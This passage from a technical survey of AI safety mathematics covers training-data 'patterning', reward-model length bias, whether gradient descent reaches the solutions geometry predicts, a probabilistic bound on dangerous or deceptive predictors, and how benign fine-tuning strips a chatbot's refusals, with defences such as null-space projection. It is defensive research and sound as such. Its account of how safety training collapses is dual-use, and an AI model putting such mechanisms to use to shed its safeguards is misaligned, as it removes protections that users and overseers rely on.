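3. After rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to 1, the average of $\phi$ has moved by $-n\beta h\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$.

Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

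Because the covariance uses only samples from the original posterior, one sampling run can estimate the effect of every training example. The effect of a larger shift in the data is the average of the effects of the examples in it.

A model with one weight confirms the formula. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, so the loss is $w^2$, and the new source contains an example whose answer is 1, with loss $(w-1)^2$. Then $\Delta L=1-2w$. The variance of $w$ is $1/(2n\beta)$, so with $\phi=w$ the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ is $-1/(n\beta)$, and $\chi=1/(n\beta)$. The average weight should therefore rise by $h$. Minimising the mixed loss $(1-h)w^2+h(w-1)^2$ also gives $w=h$.

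### From a target to a dataset

Let $\mu$ be the list of averages for several observables, and let $dh$ list small changes in the weight given to each training example. If $\chi$ is now the matrix of all the susceptibilities, with one row per observable and one column per example, then to first order

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,$$

leaving out the constant $n\beta$. Interpretability reads this equation from right to left: it asks what a change in the data does to the network. Patterning starts with the desired change $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$.

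There are usually far more examples than observables, so many solutions exist, and patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. That solution contains no part that $\chi$ would turn into zero, because such a part would add to its size without any effect. It must therefore be a combination of the rows of $\chi$, which we can write as $dh=\chi^{\top}a$. Substituting gives $\chi\chi^{\top}a=d\mu$, and if the rows are independent,

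$$dh=\chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}d\mu=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu.$$

The matrix $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $\chi$. It exists even when the rows of $\chi$ are not independent, but then no re-weighting can achieve some targets. Suppose two observables both rise by 1 per unit of weight on example X and fall by 1 per unit on example Y. To raise both by 1, we shift half a unit of weight from Y to X. No re-weighting can raise one and lower the other, and the pseudoinverse gives zero change for that target. If we try to raise only the first by 1, the pseudoinverse shifts a quarter of a unit from Y to X, which raises both by half. This is the closest achievable result, but it also raises the second observable, which we did not want.

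The matrix pairs patterns in the data with patterns in the observables, and each pair has a strength $\sigma$. A target that matches the observable pattern of a pair needs a re-weighting of size $1/\sigma$, and a target orthogonal to all the observable patterns is unreachable. If a dangerous skill and a useful one responded in the same way to all the available data, re-weighting could not remove one and keep the other, at least to first order. A developer would need new examples to separate them. Targets that match weak pairs are also hard to reach, because they require large changes in the data and the equation holds only for small ones.

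### Turning a circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Models like this develop an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated phrases. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, the circuit predicts "Potter". Heads in the first layer identify the token before each position, and heads in the second layer use this to find the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and copy it.

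For each training token, the researchers measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads. The second-strongest pattern in these measurements linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit in the weights. The equation therefore implies that re-weighting tokens by how strongly they show this pattern should change the circuit. In the training loss, the researchers gave the tokens that showed it most strongly a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens without the pattern had a weight of 1, and borderline tokens had a weight in between. The researchers trained four models at each setting.

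The circuit barely formed with a weight of 0. It formed earlier than usual with weights of 2 and 4, and its heads became better at finding repeated phrases. Models trained normally had one or two induction heads, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

Blocking the circuit had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets. With one model trained per setting, normal training gave the lowest loss on ordinary text and blocking the circuit gave the highest, as expected given that repeated phrases are common. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion runs of the model on a sample, roughly 500 times the compute used to train it. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows faster with model size than measurement compute does.

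The experiment shows that the measurements pick out the right data, but it doesn't show that they would do so for a structure nobody has described yet. The result was arguably predictable, since a model that is never trained to continue repeated phrases is unlikely to learn how. Anyone who knew about induction circuits could have looked for repeated phrases without measuring susceptibilities.

### Choosing between two rules

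The parentheses task is a harder test, because the aim is to choose which of two complete solutions the network learns. Here the observables are the local learning coefficients of the two solutions. To favour Nested, the target is to lower its coefficient and raise that of Equal-Count. If the two rows of $\chi$ are equally long and at right angles to each other, the patterning equation reduces to

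$$dh\;\propto\;\chi^{\text{Equal-Count}}-\chi^{\text{Nested}}.$$

An example should therefore get more weight if it adds more complexity to Equal-Count than to Nested.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training sequences on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

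- *Almost nested* sequences are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as `(())))`. The measurements predicted that these would make Nested more complex.
- *Almost equal* sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and their running balance spends most of its time below zero, as in `)))(()`. The measurements predicted that these would make Equal-Count more complex.

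Both rules answer "false" for every such sequence, so adding them does not show which rule is correct. The researchers built one new dataset with many almost nested sequences and another with many almost equal ones, and removed some of the other "false" sequences to make room. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data. The table gives average accuracy on the sequences excluded from training, where a network that follows Nested scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

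| Training data | Coefficient of Nested | Coefficient of Equal-Count | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | fell sharply | fell less | 0.497 |

The almost nested sequences worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal sequences also moved the networks in the intended direction, toward Nested. Wang and Murfet had designed that dataset to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but it lowered both coefficients. Nested still gained an advantage because its coefficient fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes.

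That failure matters for safety because the networks' accuracy alone would not have revealed it. With slightly different numbers, the same error could have pushed training the wrong way. It was also easier to get every network to learn the wrong rule than to make the right rule common. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how rare the added sequences are. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal, so adding almost nested ones changes the data more.

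### How patterning differs from choosing data by hand

Patterning acts only through the training data, like filtering or fine-tuning, but the developer selects the examples differently. A developer who knows about an ambiguity can add examples that settle it. In the parentheses task, patterning instead shifted the outcome with sequences on which the two rules agree, which nobody would choose by reading their labels.

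Susceptibilities can also be used to take account of patterns spread over many examples. Gordon, Murfet and colleagues show in *Towards Spectroscopy* that susceptibilities break down into contributions from separate patterns, or modes, in the data distribution. Wang and Murfet argue that simple filtering may miss such a pattern or damage others, whereas susceptibilities could in principle be used to add up the pattern's many small effects.

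This advantage depends on having example networks for each behaviour. In the parentheses task, the researchers already had networks that followed each rule and measured the susceptibilities on those networks. A developer who wants to favour an honest model over a deceptive one may have no confirmed example of either.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a model of practical size. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers during training, and many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, trained on 74,508 pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

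The researchers measured the bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, while the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in Hard ones. The original model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy comparisons and lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, computed a weight for every training pair, and retrained the model. A finer target had separate goals for each of five subject areas. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

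| Test | Original | Three goals | Fifteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Easy comparisons | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Harmless questions that sound alarming (Easy) | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the coarse target, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on safety questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is to answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The re-weighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, partly because the preferred answers were long. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on Hard comparisons.

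Because patterning ties each weight to a particular example, a developer can find out why something went wrong, as this case shows. But the researchers found the problem because the benchmark happened to include such questions. The target did not cover refusals, and the mathematics does not protect properties that the target leaves out.

The weights also worked on other models without new measurements. They raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights saves computation, since the original measurements took about 2,000 hours on a top-end graphics processor.

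Other methods also reduce the bias. SteerRM suppresses formatting features while a model runs, without retraining, and has raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on a different model. Collecting more data works much better where a developer can afford it. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on the Hard comparisons.

The observables in this experiment were losses on a benchmark, averaged over weights near the trained model. The result shows that the patterning equation is useful at this scale. But because these losses describe behaviour more directly than internal structure, the result is weaker evidence that control has to work through a network's internal algorithms. Wang and colleagues relate the method to influence functions, which are older techniques for estimating how each training example affects a model's predictions.

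### Do the measurements describe the network?

In one experiment, susceptibilities correctly predicted how changing the training data would affect learning, which is good evidence for the measurement. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They varied the density, the chance that a square is filled before they discard the grids without a path. Susceptibilities measured at the squares that had to be filled to complete the path indicated that lower densities would make this skill easier to learn. When the researchers then retrained the model, it learned to form paths faster on data weighted towards low densities and more slowly on data weighted towards high ones. The loss and the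 size of its gradient indicated this result less clearly.

Ji and colleagues looked for the connection between geometry and internal structure in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They used experiments on the network's activations to identify 26 components that help it match brackets. They then measured the landscape around each of its 144 attention heads and neuron blocks at 154 points in training, and compared this with how much removing that component changed the model's predictions. The median correlation between changes in the landscape's average steepness and changes in a component's effect was 0.51.

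However, most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. Pairing a component's steepness with the typical effect of all components gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50. At the end of training, ranking components by their estimated learning coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

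They also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its normal size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the network the researchers meant to study. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to hold the samples in place, the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the samples to a region where predictions stay almost the same. The retraining experiments suggest that earlier susceptibility estimates were at least useful. The sampler result does not show that those estimates were wrong, but they may not have accurately measured the geometry near the trained weights.

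The theory of the estimates is also incomplete. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimated susceptibilities converge to the true values as the amount of data grows. But the patterning equation uses the pseudoinverse, and Wang and colleagues point out that the pseudoinverse of an accurate matrix estimate can still be inaccurate. If a true strength is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the error is tiny, but the prescribed change in the data is half what it should be. A standard correction limits the influence of such weak pairs, but Wang and colleagues did not use it.

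*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over weights sampled around one fixed network, so it does not show whether the same response would appear each time training continued from that network.

### Control without a certificate

Patterning produces a dataset but proves nothing about the networks trained on it. Even if every prediction in the parentheses task had been correct, someone would still have had to check what each network did.

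Turning the method into a guarantee would require several results, including a bound on the error of the linear approximation for changes of realistic size. Such a bound may be far from useful at present. In the reward-model experiment, the typical weight changed by more than half its original value, and 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the better and worse answers in those pairs. Wang and colleagues say that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its success at this strength is an experimental finding.

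A theorem connecting the observable to the behaviour is also missing. A low learning coefficient makes a solution more probable but does not show whether it is safe. Wang and Murfet suggest targets such as requiring that no component respond to deceptive patterns in the data. A network could meet that target on the patterns used to measure it and still deceive people in some other way. Wang and Murfet describe such applications as prospects and say that the link between observables and safety needs further study.

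Experiments can support a statistical claim about training runs. All 100 networks trained on the almost nested data learned Equal-Count. If those runs had been independent, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the chance of a different outcome is below about 3%. But the runs shared ten starting points and ten data orderings, so the real bound is weaker. It also applies only to that architecture and dataset.

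A developer could still combine the two approaches, using patterning to make a safe network more likely and a verifier to check the trained network. Verification is feasible for a small controller, but no such check exists for a large language model, so the developer would have to rely on the theory's prediction of where training ends. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

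## Does training end where the geometry predicts?

Arguments from volume and simplicity describe which solutions are common among the weights that fit the data. A guarantee also requires knowing which solution the optimiser will reach. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

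### Descending and sampling

Developers train most networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant. At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short distance downhill. *Langevin dynamics*, a standard way to sample from a posterior, also moves downhill but adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. If it ran forever with tiny steps, it would visit each region of weights in proportion to the region's posterior probability. SGD stops after a finite time, and its only noise comes from the choice of batch.

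For example, suppose a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, outputs $uv^2$ and the correct answer is always 0, so the loss is $u^2v^4$. The loss is zero on two lines, $u=0$ and $v=0$. It grows as the square of the distance from the first line and as the fourth power of the distance from the second, so their local learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the share of the posterior near the first line (away from the crossing point) shrinks towards zero, roughly as $n^{-1/4}$.

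Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $v^2-2u^2$ constant, because $v^2$ always falls twice as fast as $u^2$. If $v^2-2u^2$ is positive at the start, the weights end on the line $u=0$. This happens for 39% of starting points when they are spread evenly in all directions, however many examples there are. The weights then stay there, because every example's gradient is zero on that line, so the choice of batch adds no noise.

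Theorists have known for some time when SGD should agree with the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise were constant and equal in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) approximates the posterior near an optimum using the fluctuations of SGD with a fixed step size. But real gradient noise varies with direction and position, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise can also get trapped in a local minimum, whereas the posterior cannot.

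Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offer a partial solution in *Almost Bayesian*. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. This describes the neighbourhood that training has reached, but a guarantee also requires predicting which neighbourhood that will be.

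### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison in their paper *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They did this a million times from random starting points, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images, for which there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists of answers. For the posterior, they drew another million lists from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network with random weights.

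The two methods agreed closely. Under both, a few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability, and the methods' probabilities for a common list typically differed by less than a factor of ten. They also agreed, somewhat less closely, for other optimisers, architectures and datasets. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple, accurate functions is mostly present before training begins, and that SGD adds only second-order corrections.

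Those corrections could still matter for safety. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior's probability but only 97.70% of SGD's. Both samples had a million draws, so the remainders would be about equal if the two distributions were identical. They were 0.04% and 2.30%, so SGD seems to produce unusual functions much more often than the approximate posterior does. A developer who wants to rule out a failure that occurs in one training run out of a thousand would need to know which functions make up that 2.30%.

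They also tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent for an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. This limit is much easier to analyse than real training. But ten million samples from it did not include some functions that SGD finds, in total, about a third of the time.

### A solution that comes and goes

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the trade-off between loss and complexity predicts the course of training. Its 2.65-million-parameter transformers read a series of up to 16 examples and predict each answer from the examples before it. Each answer is a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. The weights in this sum, called the task, are not shown to the transformer and come from a fixed list of $M$ tasks.

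A network can solve this by memorising the list, which gives the lowest loss on the training data, or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. The theory predicts that when $M$ is small, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it. For larger $M$, ridge regression is simpler and almost as accurate, so training should reach it first and move to memorising later, if at all.

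| Number of tasks | What the networks did |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | approached ridge regression, then switched to memorising |
| 182 and 256 | ended somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | reached ridge regression and stayed there |

Estimates of the local learning coefficient mostly supported this explanation. The coefficient of the memorising solution rose with $M$ and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the point where networks began to pass near ridge regression on the way to memorising. Above 32 tasks, the memorising solution's coefficient unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean the trained networks only partly implement the ideal memorising method.

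The last row of the table fits the theory less well. For any finite $M$, the posterior must eventually favour memorising, because with enough data it always favours the solution with lower loss. The networks never switched to memorising. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility during training, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but they reach no firm conclusion. The formula also depends on the number of examples rather than the number of training steps, and nobody has derived the conversion between them. A developer who wanted to keep the general solution therefore could not use the theory to predict whether further training would replace it.

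### Generalising late

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies this in 100 training runs on addition modulo 53, which is like adding hours on a 53-hour clock. Each network had 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs. The estimated learning coefficient rose, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, even though the estimate used only the training data. This fits the idea that training moved from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general one.

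The evidence for that order is the measured curve, since the paper's formulas do not establish it. With these settings, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical general one, but these figures are not comparable because the first assumes a frozen input layer and the second counts both layers.

Even if the order is right, the delay shows a limit of the theory. The training data never changed, so a posterior that favours the general solution at the end of training also favoured it during the long period of memorising. Stopping training during that period would have left a network that had only memorised the data. The paper treats which solution is statistically preferred and when SGD moves as separate questions, and says that a complete theoretical link between them remains open.

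### A bound that allows for optimiser bias

A guarantee might hold even if SGD does not match a posterior exactly, as long as training does not favour dangerous solutions too strongly. Bengio and colleagues take this approach for their predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training target is also a posterior, but over facts about the world rather than over weights.

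They sort predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of predictors at random initialisation and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of dangerous predictors, those that would raise the log-odds of a chosen harmful event by more than a set threshold when deployed behind the safety filter. The comparison is with a system that never answers. Two numbers then matter:

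- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that fraction, so that $\nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal{A}\mid B)$ for every band $B$ and every step $t$.

The proof averages over the bands:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A})=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

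The theorem formally assumes only that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists and that training never produces predictors that had zero probability at the start. The bound is useful only if the product is small, and the case for that rests on further requirements:

- The training loss is zero only for the honest posterior.
- The training data distinguish established facts from records that somebody said something.
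- Nothing in training rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, and training treats alike any futures that the prior cannot tell apart.
- Questions relevant to safety get at least a fixed share of the weight in the loss.
- The code around the predictor makes its choices by explicit, audited rules.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome.
- The honest posterior is itself safe behind the filter over a whole deployment. Otherwise the bands with the lowest loss could consist mostly of dangerous predictors.

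### Counting dangerous predictors

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is about coordination. Suppose each predictor makes 1,000 yes-or-no safety judgements, and one loss band consists of all those with exactly ten errors. A harmful plan succeeds only if five particular judgements are wrong. If every set of ten errors is equally common, the dangerous fraction of the band is

$$\frac{10\cdot9\cdot8\cdot7\cdot6}{1000\cdot999\cdot998\cdot997\cdot996}\approx3\times10^{-11}.$$

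With a million different plans of this kind, the fraction would be at most 0.003%. If training made dangerous predictors a hundred times more common, the bound would still be 0.3%.

Now suppose the judgements come in 200 groups of five, and all five in a group go wrong together because they depend on one shared belief, such as whether a certain user is a doctor. Ten errors then mean two wrong groups. If the plan works only if one particular group is wrong, the dangerous fraction is 2 in 200, or 1%.

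Bengio and colleagues give a larger example, in which harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's filter misses the danger 100 times for each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 misses would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. If a single mistake caused all the misses, the probability would be 1%.

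A refined version of the bound separates the sources of trouble. Within a band $B$, the dangerous fraction after $t$ steps is at most

$$\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\log N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

The last term measures how rare coordinated errors are. It grows with $d_B$, roughly the number of possible questions. $N_H$ counts the harmful patterns, and $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for an initialisation that favours them. $K_B(t)$ covers the optimiser's own bias, and is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any feature that affects training, such as gradient size or curvature, could raise the chance that a predictor is dangerous. The refined bound assumes that training favours some predictors in a band over others only through such features. The paper also warns that the last term can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions that take up much of the volume.

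### Could training find the danger by accident?

The key premise is that the features the optimiser responds to carry little information about where dangerous predictors are. Bengio and colleagues reason that training penalises wrong answers, including those about harm, but never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Among predictors with the same loss, any link between these features and danger would therefore be a coincidence.

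The experiments on parentheses give reason for doubt. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, so they belonged to the same loss band, and nothing in training rewarded one over the other. Yet weight decay and the number of layers affected which rule the networks learned, and patterning did so through the learning coefficient. The geometry did carry information about behaviour outside the training data. If a dangerous solution were the simpler one, training could favour it even if harmful behaviour was never rewarded.

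A defender of the bound can reply that those two rules differed only on sequences excluded from training, whereas this design includes questions about harm in the loss. A dangerous predictor would get those questions wrong and move to a higher band. But nobody has yet built a training objective that meets all the requirements.

Mingard and colleagues' results raise a related problem for the counting argument. Their randomly initialised networks were vastly more likely to compute some functions than others, with a strong bias towards simple ones. A dangerous pattern with a short description, such as "rate everything from this user as safe", could therefore be far more common at initialisation than a count of error patterns suggests. Initialisation can also help if every prediction starts near 50%, because a random predictor is then unlikely to be confident that a dangerous action is safe.

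Reinforcement learning would supply the missing information directly, because it rewards a model for the effects of its outputs. Bengio and colleagues agree and exclude it from the predictor's training. They also exclude choosing between saved versions of the model by how they perform after deployment. The bound therefore does not cover chatbots that developers train with human feedback.

Another objection is that training might produce an *inner optimiser*, a goal-directed process inside the network that nobody intended. The paper replies that harm still requires a coordinated pattern of errors, whatever their cause, and that such patterns are rare at any given loss. This reply seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because an inner optimiser is a single mechanism that would coordinate many errors. $R_{\text{shell}}$ already includes such correlations, since it is defined as the true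 fraction, but the paper acknowledges that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice.

### What would settle the question

A convergence theorem for realistic training would show that training ends where the geometry predicts. It would have to cover a finite network, an ordinary optimiser and a limited number of steps, and bound the probability of ending in each kind of solution. Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who reject the limit on optimiser bias. It assumes that the predictor approaches the honest posterior as computing power grows, and concludes that the predictor inherits the posterior's safety. Because the argument assumes this convergence, it does not answer the question either.

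Researchers could test the theory by predicting, before they train a large model, which solution it will learn and when. Repeated failures would show that the theory does not hold at the sizes that matter. To test the bound, the paper proposes training many predictors, searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones, and checking whether gradients or curvature can identify stand-ins for them. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. By the rule of three, a thousand independent runs without a dangerous predictor would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%, and few developers could afford to train a large model a thousand times.

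## Does safety survive later training?

Fine-tuning can remove a chatbot's refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 extra examples of refusal, after which it gave no unsafe answers on their test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, and it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell less, from 66% to 52%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in models that process sound.

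The damage also accumulates with successive rounds of fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three subjects in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming.

Many researchers try to prevent this by keeping updates away from the directions in weight space that matter for safety. They disagree about whether this can be enough.

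### Why an unrelated update should be harmless

Safety seems to depend on few directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a correction built from only 20 directions to restore the safety of models fine-tuned on harmful data. If safety does depend on so few directions, an update for an unrelated task should almost never affect them.

The squared coordinates of a random step of length 1 in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry each square has the same average, $1/n$. A subspace of $d$ dimensions therefore contains an average of $d/n$ of the step's squared length. With 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 7 million.

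*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves a version of this result but argues that it is falsely reassuring. The new task determines the direction of real updates, so they are not random. A developer can respond by deliberately removing the sensitive part of each update.

### Null-space projection

The method GuardSpace does this layer by layer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run several hundred harmful prompts through the model and record the activations $x$ that enter each weight matrix $W$. They then find the directions that none of these activations use, called the null space. Let $N$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation in those directions, so that $Nx=0$ for every recorded $x$. Training may change $W$ only by adding a matrix of the form $MN$, which gives

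$$(W+MN)\,x=Wx+M(Nx)=Wx.$$

The layer's output on the recorded activations stays the same no matter how training changes $M$. If this holds in every layer, the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each sampled prompt do not change.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 56% of new malicious prompts, compared with 3.6% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace and 2.4% before this fine-tuning. Removing the projection from GuardSpace raised its rate of harmful answers to 52%, while accuracy in mathematics hardly changed (28.0% with the projection and 28.6% without it).

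The exact guarantee covers only the sampled prompts. Suppose all their activations lie along $(1,0)$. A new harmful prompt with activation $(0.9,0.1)$ has a small component in the unprotected direction, so training can change the model's response to it. With 120 sampled prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 4% to 6% when more than about 220 were sampled. But protecting more activations leaves less room to learn. Many layers of this model take 4,096 numbers as input, so protecting 4,096 linearly independent activations would leave such a layer no null space.

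The choice of coordinates also matters. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) first froze the individual weights most important for safety. Freezing 10% of the weights lowered the score for unsafe answers under four kinds of attack, measured after fine-tuning, from 53.8 to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. When they rewrote the weights in coordinates based on the model's activations on safety examples, freezing 10% lowered the score to 14.7.

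A more basic objection is that there may be no separate safety directions to protect. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights and removed those directions from later updates. Harmfulness fell, but so did performance on the new task. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, both good and bad. GuardSpace derives its directions from activations on harmful prompts instead, which may be why it lost so little accuracy. However, its model solved 28% of the problems, which makes this a weak test of how much the model can still learn.

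### Curvature and the Alignment Instability Condition

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that even if sensitive directions exist and the first update avoids them, later updates may not. It divides alignment into skills, such as refusing harmful requests. Each skill has a set of prompts with ideal responses, and the safety loss is the fall in the average log-probability the model gives to those responses.

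The *Fisher information matrix* measures how sensitive a skill is to each change in the weights. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, it is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],$$

averaged over the skill's prompts and the model's own responses. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ from a model that already performs the skill perfectly, the safety loss is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ and refuses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. Then $F=p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Small changes in the weight hardly affect a model that is nearly certain to refuse.

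The *sensitive subspace* consists of the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest. Let $P$ be the projection onto it, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and $H$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
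2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first update almost misses the sensitive subspace: $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds: $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert\ge\gamma$.

Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the weights after time $t$ are

$$\theta(t)=\theta^*-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

The second condition means that the term $-tg$ has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The third means that the next term does have one, so the weights drift into the subspace by an amount proportional to $t^2$. The safety loss depends on the square of that drift, so it should grow as $t^4$, with a leading term of at least $\gamma^2t^4/8$. The paper calls this a quartic law and uses it to explain why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

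### A model with two weights

Let the weights be $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-cxy$, and the safety loss is $\tfrac{k}{2}y^2$, so only $y$ matters for safety. At the start, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is $(-1,0)$. It has no $y$ component, so checking the first update would reveal no problem.

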